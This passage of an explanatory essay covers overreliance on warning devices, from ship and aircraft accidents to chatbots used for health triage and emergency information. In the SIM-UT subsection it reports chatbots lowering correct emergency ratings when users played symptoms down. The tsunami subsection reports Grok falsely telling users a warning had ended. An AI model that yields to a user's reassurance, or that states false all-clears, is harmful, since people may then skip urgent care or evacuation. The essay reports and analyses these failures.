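People can also come to depend on a machine because they lose some of their own ability to do its job, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would. The best-known recent evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

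*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI software before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be quite small. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

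In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 in the period before AI to 1,382 in the period after it. Doctors may have hurried because they had more patients. No group of centres went without AI over the same months, so the study can't rule this out.

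Detection with the software running was about 25%, also lower than before. If the software helps and the doctors' skills had stayed the same, detection should have risen. Either something such as workload reduced detection in every procedure, or the doctors' skills had declined by more than the software could make up for. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres assigned procedures at random once they had the software, so the comparison between 25% and 22% should be fair. But with about 700 patients in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

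"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if AI was responsible. These doctors had each done thousands of colonoscopies, and a few months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for a marker on the screen and searched less actively when there wasn't one. Lost skill would take retraining to recover, but a lapse in attention might disappear within days of switching the software off. Researchers could find out which it was by following the same doctors for some months without the software.

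*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, however, treats their results as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from working with the software. Both learning and deskilling could occur, in different doctors or with different ways of using the software.

Suppose that, compared with never having bought the software, a hospital's detection rate is 3 percentage points higher when the software is on and 6 points lower when it is off. The hospital then finds more adenomas overall only if the software runs in more than two thirds of procedures. Above that level the average patient benefits, but patients examined when the system is down are still less likely to have an adenoma found than if the hospital had never bought it.

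## Accidents in which people depended on one source

After a serious accident, investigators can question survivors, replay recordings and test the equipment, so they can often work out what people were looking at and why it reassured them.

### The loose cable on the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Visibility was good and the sea was calm. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the navigation error to an antenna cable.

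The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track from Bermuda to Boston using positions from a GPS receiver. Less than an hour after departure, the antenna cable came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signals. It switched to dead reckoning, calculating each new position from the last known one using the ship's compass heading and speed. This method did not account for sideways drift from wind and current. For more than 34 hours, an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off its track at an average of half a mile an hour. Over some 600 miles, the ship strayed from its course by less than two degrees, too small an error for anyone on board to feel.

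The receiver signaled the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and displayed the letters SOL and DR in small characters on a screen about three inches high. It also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid and closed an electrical switch that could have set off an external alarm. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, nobody had connected an external alarm, and the autopilot did not read the "invalid" mark.

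STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blank or frozen positions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would check whether a position was valid. The industry's data standard had no code for a GPS receiver using dead reckoning, but the NTSB thought STN Atlas should still have made its autopilot read the mark that showed a position was invalid.

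The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad positions, which sounded if its own dead-reckoning estimate differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed until the ship reached the shoal. This was a common-cause failure, because the alarm relied on the same instruments as the position it was checking.

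A comparison with an independent source would have revealed the drift much sooner. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which found its position from radio stations on land. Near Bermuda the two receivers could differ by up to a mile even when both were working, so the alarm would have needed a looser limit. But if the drift was steady, an alarm set at two miles would have sounded within about six hours.

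### How a backup becomes the main check

The officers had seen the GPS lose its satellites before, which they called "chopping". The map on the radar screen would jump about for a few minutes, SOL and DR would appear on the receiver, and the autopilot's alarm would usually sound. They had therefore learned to recognise bad GPS data by the alarm and the jumping map. But a complete and lasting loss of signal produced a smooth, plausible track and no alarm.

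The NTSB suggested that this experience had led to a "primary/backup inversion", a term it credits to two human factors researchers. The letters on the receiver were the primary sign of its condition and the alarm was a backup, but the officers came to depend on the alarm alone. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, had posed the research question of when operators use warning systems "as primary devices rather than as backup devices" and whether doing so is sound. A backup that catches most of a careful person's mistakes can still be a poor replacement for careful checking.

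STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in supervising a system that never went wrong, and had proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

Moving the antenna may have contributed to the accident. The cruise line had moved it four months earlier to stop the chopping, and the officers complained about the chopping much less afterwards. The antenna cable ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB could not determine what pulled the cable loose.

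### The checks that were available

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with it. Each officer who copied down the numbers must have overlooked the letters SOL and DR on the same small screen. The captain supervised conscientiously, visiting the bridge and looking at the chart and the radar map, but the radar map also showed the GPS position, so the four or five displays he had all repeated the same error.

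The bridge also had several sources that did not depend on the GPS.

| Source | What it could have shown | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C receiver | The ship's true position | The second officer considered it a spare, for use if the GPS failed |
| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | It was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of 3 |
| Radar | Nantucket, on the 12-mile range | The second officer had switched to the 6-mile range |
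| First buoy in the shipping lane | That the ship was not in the lane | Another buoy, 15 miles away, appeared on the radar at the expected time |
| Second buoy | The same | The second officer didn't see it but told the captain that he had |
| Lookouts | Red lights on the island, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |

The chief officer, who was on watch before the second officer, testified that he had compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 5pm and 6pm and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because by 7pm the ship was passing the wrong buoy, so the two positions should have differed by many miles. The NTSB found no sign of a fault in the Loran-C and concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two. The chief officer may have misremembered, or glanced at the Loran-C and seen roughly what he expected.

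The second officer explained that he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have failed to pick it up. There was some reason for his confidence. Suppose the chance of a badly wrong GPS position on any watch is 1 in 1,000, and an officer on the correct course fails to spot a buoy one time in 20. Missing one buoy then raises the probability of a GPS error only to about 2%. But 2% was ample reason to walk to the chart room and read the Loran-C, since that takes a minute and 1,509 people were on board. If lookouts on the correct course would report such red lights only one time in 100, their report raises the probability to about 67%, and he should then have called the captain.

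### Take-off warnings that did not sound

An aircraft taking off needs its flaps and slats, the movable panels at the back and front of each wing that give extra lift at low speed. Pilots extend them while working through a checklist. If they forget, a horn should sound when they push the throttles forward, so silence normally means the aircraft is ready.

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. It barely climbed, hit a light pole and crashed onto a road, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. According to the NTSB's *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988), the probable cause was that the crew had not used the taxi checklist to make sure the flaps and slats were extended, and a loss of electrical power to the take-off warning contributed to the accident.

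*McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, lists three conditions for the take-off warning to sound. The aircraft had to be on the ground, a throttle had to be at least a third of the way forward, and the flap lever's position had to differ from the setting the crew had entered in a small computer. All three conditions were met at Detroit, where the pilots had entered the correct setting, 11 degrees, but never moved the lever. Engine power began to rise 44 seconds before the stall warning started, and the recorder picked up no take-off warning in that time.

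The stall warning had a redundant power supply and worked, but it came only as the aircraft was leaving the runway. The take-off warning had a single supply, and investigators traced its loss of power to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. They could not tell whether someone had pulled the breaker, it had tripped unnoticed, or it was closed but not conducting current. Pilots sometimes pull a breaker to silence a nuisance alarm, so the cry-wolf effect is one possible explanation, but the half-hour of recording before the crash contains no nuisance alarms.

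In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, the NTSB cited flight 255 as another primary/backup inversion, in which the crew apparently relied on the warning instead of checking the flaps. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The controllers had just changed the runway, and the pilots had to look up whether their aircraft was too heavy for the new one. They then missed a turn on the way to it. These distractions might have made them forget the checklist without thinking about the alarm at all. An investigator can establish that a crew didn't check the flaps, but not that they would have checked them without an alarm.

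Other people had a chance to notice the mistake. *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) lists six lines of defence that Wiener had proposed at the public hearing into the crash: the responsible pilot, the other pilot, incidental cues such as unusual sounds, warning devices, people outside the cockpit, and machines that act by themselves. Two Northwest pilots in other aircraft watched flight 255 go past, and both later recalled that its flaps were extended, but the wreckage showed that they were not. The pilots probably saw, or remembered, what an aircraft normally looks like on take-off.

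A year later, 14 people died at Dallas-Fort Worth when a Delta Boeing 727 tried to take off without its flaps and slats properly set. The FAA's *Facts of the Accident* attributes the crash to the same combination of poor cockpit discipline and a failed take-off warning.

### The same failure at Madrid

The lessons from Detroit did not prevent a very similar accident 21 years later. On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82, the same type of aircraft as flight 255, crashed on take-off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The crew had already abandoned one take-off because a temperature probe was giving a high reading, according to Lacagnina's (2012) summary of the final report by CIAIAC, the Spanish accident investigation commission. They returned to the ramp for repairs and taxied out again after an hour's delay.

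Under their procedures, the crew had several chances to catch the error. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the pilots did not move the flap lever after starting the engines, did not check the lever and indicator lights, and left the flaps out of the take-off briefing. They made their final check before take-off without really looking at the instruments. The same two people, delayed and probably in a hurry, were responsible for all these checks, so the checks were far from independent. The take-off warning also did not sound, and according to the Aviation Safety Network, investigators could not reliably establish why.

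CIAIAC examined a relay in the system that senses whether the aircraft is on the ground. When it is, the relay should switch off the probe's heater and allow the take-off warning to work. If the relay failed in its flight position, the probe would overheat and the warning would stay silent. Mechanics at Madrid disconnected the heater, which got rid of the high reading. If a failed relay caused that reading, they removed the only visible sign that the take-off warning was not working.

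The two failures at Madrid would then have had a shared cause. The fault that disabled the warning would also have sent the crew back to the ramp and interrupted their routine, making them more likely to forget the flaps. Multiplying the chance that the alarm fails by the chance that the crew forgets the flaps would therefore badly understate the risk of both happening.

In an earlier incident at Lanzarote, a crew took off with flaps and slats retracted and survived. CIAIAC found that the warning had not sounded because the aircraft was in flight mode while still on the ground. A breaker for one of the ground-control relays had tripped, and the crew had trouble spotting it because frequent handling had turned its white marking grey.

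After the Detroit crash, the manufacturer recommended testing the take-off warning before every flight. The Independent's *Madrid crash jet flaps 'not set for take off'* reports that Spanair tested it before an aircraft's first flight of the day, but only sometimes at stopovers. If an aircraft makes six flights a day and a fault disables the warning during one flight in 1,000, testing only in the morning means the warning will not work on about one take-off in 400. If the crew tested it just before each take-off, they would almost never take off with a failed warning they didn't know about.

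### Switching off a second safeguard

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automatic system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. Uber had deliberately switched off a safeguard, whereas the safeguards on the ship and the aircraft had failed. Investigators concluded that the operator wasn't watching the road because her phone had distracted her.

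The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its system was driving so that the two would not interfere. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Its designers had also made it wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident, the Volvo braking system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the speed of impact to below 10 miles an hour in the others. The simulations were the manufacturer's own, but they suggest that the disabled system could well have saved her.

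Each decision had a reason. Two systems that can both brake will brake unnecessarily more often than one, and a car that stops suddenly for no reason can cause a crash. But Uber was depending on the operator to make up for whatever the machines missed, and some months earlier it had gone from two people per car to one. The operator's job was repetitive and involved supervising a system that usually worked, and volunteers in the complacency experiments missed malfunctions under those conditions. After the accident, Uber kept Volvo's braking switched on and put a second person back in the car, so the technical conflict was evidently solvable.

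### When two sources disagree

A second source can also cause an accident if people don't know which source to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were on course to collide at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The units on two approaching aircraft exchange signals so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

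A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone with some of his equipment down for maintenance, noticed late that a Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were on a collision course. He ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, while the cargo jet's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

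The controller had given the DHL crew no instruction and expected them to stay level. The possible combinations were therefore:

| | DHL jet descends (TCAS) | DHL jet stays level (controller's expectation) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs (TCAS)** | They separate | They separate |
| **Tupolev descends (controller)** | They collide | They separate |

The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both had followed the same source, they would probably have avoided the collision. International guidance on such conflicts was incomplete and partly contradictory at the time. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller orders the opposite. The rule makes sense because TCAS gets its information directly from the other aircraft and coordinates the two manoeuvres, whereas the controller's radar picture is slightly old and does not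 show what TCAS has advised. Wiener had warned in 1993 that safety systems should not give conflicting commands, although his example was a conflict between TCAS and the ground proximity warning system.

Always following the machine would be a bad rule, because the machine does not always provide the most direct evidence. At Überlingen, TCAS did provide more direct evidence than the controller. On the Royal Majesty, the NTSB concluded that the unfamiliar lights and the missing buoy should have taken precedence over the electronic display. Seeing an unfamiliar light is more direct evidence of a ship's position than a computer's estimate from speed and heading.

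The right priority also depends on how much harm obeying a false warning would do. Wiener and Curry describe two accidents from the 1970s in which the consequences of obeying were very different. At Denver, a stall warning went off as a Texas International jet reached about 150 knots on the runway. Its speed and attitude were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings during take-off before, but they abandoned the take-off and ran off the end. Obeying the warning was almost bound to cause an accident, though Wiener and Curry thought the crew had little choice, because taking off in an aircraft that could not fly would have been worse. At Rochester, New York, a captain approached the runway much too fast, continued through three ground-proximity alarms and also ran off the end. Obeying those alarms would have meant flying around for another attempt, which takes a few minutes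 and some fuel.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but an automatic system that could push the nose down used only one of them at a time. False readings from a single sensor set off this system before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing's redesigned system compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they differ too much. When two identical sensors disagree, it may be impossible to tell which is right. Shutting off is a good solution for a system the aircraft can fly without, but a ship's officers still need to know where the ship is, so they need a third source, such as the depth of the water, to settle the disagreement.

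People can also be the single source. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The helicopter crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, so keeping the two apart depended largely on the crew identifying the right aircraft at night. TCAS on the jet announced traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. Its designers had blocked climb and descend instructions that close to the ground, where an order to descend could itself be fatal. The jet's pilots therefore had no instruction to follow under the priority rule from Überlingen.

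### What investigators asked for

After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB asked Raytheon to build receivers whose alarms continue until someone silences them. It believed such an alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. It probably would have, but a continuous alarm during every episode of chopping would also have given them a strong reason to find a way to disable it. People can also miss a signal when they are busy. Wiener and Curry describe an Eastern Airlines crew in 1972 who were so absorbed in a faulty indicator light that they didn't notice the autopilot had disconnected, missed a chime warning that they had left their assigned altitude, and flew into the ground near Miami.

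A warning system should also show when it has failed. After the Detroit crash, the NTSB recommended modifying the warning system's existing fail light. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA Seeks Takeoff Alarm Lights for Commercial Jets* reports that the FAA then proposed a cockpit light for commercial jets, at an estimated cost of $1,050 per aircraft. The light was cheap protection against a loss of power, but it would probably not have helped at Lanzarote, where the warning was silent because the aircraft's systems were behaving as if it were already in flight.

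Self-tests have similar gaps. The NTSB (1988) noted in a recommendation letter that the warning unit from the Detroit crash had recorded no failure in its internal self-test. Another pilot, who rode in the cockpit on the earlier flight to Saginaw, testified that the take-off warning worked after landing there, about two hours before the crash. A useful test therefore has to cover the power supply and sensors as well as the unit, and has to be run shortly before the warning is needed. Wiener and Curry recommended giving operators quick checks of this kind, like the button that tests an indicator bulb.

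The NTSB wanted the ship's autopilot to compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew to any large difference. It also recommended a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each part of a system failed. Engineers could have found the flaw on paper by asking what the position alarm would do after the GPS switched to dead reckoning. The NTSB wanted this analysis done for each finished installation because ships combine equipment from different manufacturers, and each product may work correctly alone but not together with the others.

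Cross-checking duties are hard to design. The cruise line already required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but it did not specify how, so officers could comply by checking the GPS against itself. The NTSB asked for procedures that name landmarks, depth soundings and navigation aids, and for formal training on the equipment. The second officer had received only three weeks of on-the-job training and probably saw few malfunctions in that time.

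More checks by the same people may achieve little, as the Madrid accident showed. Checklist guidelines by Degani and Wiener, which Wiener reprints, recommend repeating critical items such as flaps on more than one list and having pilots answer with the actual setting instead of "checked" or "set". The second seems more promising because a pilot has to look at the instrument to read out a number, though a tired pilot can still recite the expected one.

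The best remedy may be to remove the need for a warning. In the 1940s, crews sometimes tried to take off with locks still on the control surfaces, which kept the wind from moving them on the ground. Wiener describes how the designers of one Convair airliner attached a small block to the lever that worked the locks. Unless the crew released the locks, the block stopped the throttles from opening far enough for take-off. It needed no electricity, and pilots couldn't overlook it. But designers can't do this for most hazards, and a block on the throttles could be dangerous in an aircraft that needed power quickly.

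### The accidents that did not happen

Accident investigators study cases in which safeguards failed, so their reports can't show how often safeguards work. Suppose crews forget to set the flaps on one take-off in 100,000, and the take-off warning works 99 times in 100. In 100 million take-offs, crews would forget the flaps 1,000 times. The warning would alert 990 of those crews, who would stop and set the flaps. The other ten might crash. Investigators would then find that the warning had failed in every one of these accidents, even though it had worked 99% of the times it was needed.

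Such a warning could still have made crews less careful, but it would do net harm only if they forgot the flaps at least 100 times as often as they would without it. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how often crews forget the flaps with and without a warning, and accident reports don't include either figure.

Ground-proximity warnings show how large the unseen benefit of a warning device can be. Pilots disliked the early versions because they often gave false alarms. But Wiener and Curry reported that crashes into terrain fell dramatically after the United States required the devices in 1974, and Wiener wrote in 1993 that such crashes had virtually disappeared there. Other measures probably contributed, including ground-based altitude warnings and a ban on casual conversation in the cockpit at low altitude. Wiener and Curry thought it impossible to know how many lives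 the device had saved.

Investigators also know how each accident ended, so the important clues stand out to them. The second officer of the Royal Majesty heard the report of red lights among many routine reports and readings, after weeks in which the GPS had apparently been right. Most officers who trusted a GPS over a puzzling light in 1995 probably reached port safely.

Some of the missing evidence is easier to collect. Wiener pointed out that airlines could "keep score" of TCAS instructions to estimate how many collisions the system had prevented. Flight recorders could provide a similar count of take-off warnings that sounded in time. That count would also show which crews and airlines were forgetting to set the flaps, before one of them forgot when the alarm had failed.

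## Chatbots as a source of safety information

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whether a pain is serious or whether two medicines are safe together, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not build them as warning devices. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of American adults use chatbots for health or medical reasons. In Pew's underlying survey, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), half of chatbot users said they used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

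A smoke alarm monitors for fire all night, but a chatbot usually answers only when someone asks, so it can't help a person who doesn't suspect that anything is wrong. A chatbot also covers every subject, and good answers about sunburn are weak evidence that its answers about drug doses are good. Its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. Apple could publish a miss rate for its watch, but no chatbot company can give one for a particular user's question, because the rate depends on the subject, the wording and the model, which the company may replace within months.

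### How many emergencies ChatGPT Health rated too low

Researchers have mostly tested chatbots on triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, on 60 case descriptions in 16 versions each. For each version, the service had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). They ran the test from 9 to 11 January 2026, when the service used a version of GPT-5-mini.

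The study became known for finding that ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies too low. That figure is 33 of 64 answers, and all 64 were about two conditions. The paper's supplement gives results for four other conditions.

| Condition | Answers | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

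Across all six conditions, ChatGPT Health rated 17% of emergencies too low. Both this figure and the 52% depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither is its miss rate for real emergencies. The contrast between conditions is more informative: ChatGPT Health recognised every emergency with unmistakable signs but did badly on one that was still developing.

In one version of the asthma case, the patient had low oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and about 60% of their usual breathing strength, which together suggest the lungs are beginning to fail. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its response treated the absence of an obvious danger sign as reassuring, much as people do when an alarm stays silent.

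It also made the opposite mistake. Its answers were too urgent for 65% of the cases in which the patient could safely stay at home. That share was 34% when the description included test results and 95% when it gave only symptoms and history, which is all that most people at home can supply.

ChatGPT Health has one feature that works more like an alarm, a crisis message for people who may be suicidal. One case described a person with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 conversations that gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 that added laboratory results and vital signs. It never appeared in 64 conversations about two other people who also had active suicidal thoughts and a method. A user who knew about the message might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude from its absence that the chatbot had detected no crisis.

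### How the format changes the score

The test required a single-letter answer and ruled out follow-up questions, unlike normal chatbot use. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of their answers on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models reply in prose, the figure rose to 50%.

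All of those low-rated prose answers recommended same-day care. The scale had no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so the scoring counted "today" as a miss. For a patient whose breathing is getting worse, "today" may be soon enough if it means in an hour, but too late if it means after work.

The format had the opposite effect on a different asthma case, which was written for the replication. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter in only 4 of 25 trials but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write prose. Changing the model, the cases or the way the question is asked can therefore change a triage score a great deal.

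The replication also gives a rough idea of how useful a second chatbot is as a check. With the original prompt, the six models produced 48 answers to the four emergency cases. Eight were too low, all of them among the 12 answers to one case, the asthma attack described without measurements. If errors were independent, two answers to the same case would both be too low about 3% of the time. For two answers picked at random from the same case in these results, the figure is about 11%. Models from three companies tended to fail on the same patient, so a second chatbot is a much weaker check than its overall accuracy suggests.

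### Newer models and where they set the threshold

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) reconstructed 269 messages from medical conversations and patients' questions and tested 11 models on them. Of these messages, 51 were urgent, meaning the patient needed care the same day or sooner. The table shows the results for five models given the patient's words with no extra instructions. The last two columns apply these models' rates to 1,000 imagined conversations, 20 of them urgent.

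| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases sent to urgent care | Urgent cases caught per 1,000 | Needless urgent referrals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% | 19 | 261 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% | 17 | 179 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% | 16 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3% | 5.5% | 13 | 54 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% | 11 | 27 |

All five models are about equally good at telling urgent cases from others, with a d′ (signal detection theory's measure of this ability) between about 1.9 and 2.2. They differ mainly in their threshold for calling a case urgent, so Gemini Pro looks far more dangerous than GPT-5.4 Mini, which looks far more alarmist. These figures are rough because each miss changes a model's miss rate by two percentage points and a length limit may have cut off some of the longer answers.

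Training a model on medicine did not guarantee better results. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, missed 86% of urgent cases and had a d′ of only about 1.

Other tests of recent models found fewer misses. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on respiratory questions. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 too low, Gemini 3.5 Flash rated 8 too low, and Grok 4.1 rated 11 too low. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) ran most of their trials in March 2026, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%) too low. In 97% of all their errors, they rated the case as more urgent than it was.

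In the psychiatric test, the models often justified a low rating by citing the absence of a classic warning sign, such as active suicidal intent, even when they had identified that the person was getting much worse or could no longer keep themselves safe. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake with the asthma patient.

Human staff also make triage errors. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency department visits in which staff rated the urgency of 32% of patients too low or too high, including 3.3% rated too low. The 3.3% is a share of all patients, not just those with emergencies, so it can't be compared directly with the chatbots' miss rates. A nurse can also see signs that a patient may not think to mention to a chatbot, such as grey skin and sweating.

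### Persuading a chatbot to withdraw a warning

Unlike a smoke alarm, a chatbot can be talked out of a warning. *SIM-UT* (October 2026) simulated conversations with triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model from Google. The chatbots at first correctly identified emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. When the simulated user then played the symptoms down, with remarks like "it's basically stopped" or a worry about a wasted trip, chatbots built on all three models were prone to lower the urgency and end the conversation.

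Some of these remarks contain information. A doctor would take into account that bleeding has stopped, because that is less alarming than bleeding that continues. But frightened people also play down serious symptoms, so the remark should lower the estimated probability of an emergency only a little, and the cost of a wasted trip shouldn't lower it at all. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found a related effect in January. In cases where two neighbouring urgency levels were both acceptable, adding a remark that made light of the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%.

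A chatbot that gives way like this is a poor second source. A woman already inclined to stay at home needs a check that doesn't depend on her own judgement, but by the end of such a conversation the chatbot is repeating that judgement to her. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness, because it partly reflected suspicions doctors already had.

### False all-clears during a tsunami warning

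On 29 July 2025, after a very large earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula, authorities around the Pacific issued tsunami warnings. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) describes how Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, repeatedly gave users the false information that Hawaii's warning had ended. Grok also cited its sources incorrectly. Social media users reported similar errors in AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results.

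According to Slashdot's *AI Tools Gave False Information About Tsunami Advisories*, the danger soon passed without major damage. One critic of Google had added "+ai" to a search to make the summary appear, so their example doesn't show what an ordinary searcher would have seen. Nobody knows how many people read a false answer, or whether any of them stayed near the shore because of it.

A false all-clear can do more harm than a missed alert. If a phone fails to deliver a tsunami alert, its owner may still hear the siren and leave. Someone who hears the siren and then reads that the warning is over has a reason to disregard the siren. People normally look for confirmation after an alarm, and a chatbot now offers it faster than a neighbour can.

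The status of a warning also varies by place and changes by the hour. An answer can be true for California but false for Hawaii, or false at eight o'clock but true by midnight, so a researcher who repeats the question the next day will not see the error. However, people can easily check a chatbot's answer against a second source, because the agency that issues the warning publishes its status online.

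### When people stop answering "I don't know"

People who ask a chatbot for help can become less willing to admit that they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model.

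The researchers intended the advice to be wrong, so they chose details that online text seldom mentions and used Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that got them wrong almost every time. In the second experiment, participants who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier. People without AI answered "I don't know" 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it.

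The often-quoted fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% comes from a different comparison, which pools the conditions without a cash incentive. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

Other participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the experiment in which the researchers reminded them of this before every question.

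| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| "I don't know", money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Correct, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

With money at stake, people without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and people with it about 36 cents. Money made participants ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but most of AI's effect on how often they answered "I don't know" remained. In the final experiment the advice appeared unprompted, as it does above search results, and the effect was just as large.

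Answering more questions with AI available was reasonable if people expected the model to be right four times in five. Nothing in the experiment warned them that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. GPT-5.5 got most of the same questions right in the researchers' own checks. The fall in accuracy is harder to excuse, because it means some people gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one. The experiment measures how much damage a chatbot's errors do when they occur, but it can't show how often asking a chatbot leaves people worse off.

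The option to decline matters more with a rash or an unlabelled bottle than with a cartoon turtle, because a person who admits to not knowing may then call a doctor or a poison line. With the turtle, no one's safety was at risk, and 10 cents is a small loss.

### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot could in principle prevent some of this by saying when it is unsure. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of an AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The wording of a hedge therefore seems to matter, and designers can change it without improving the model.

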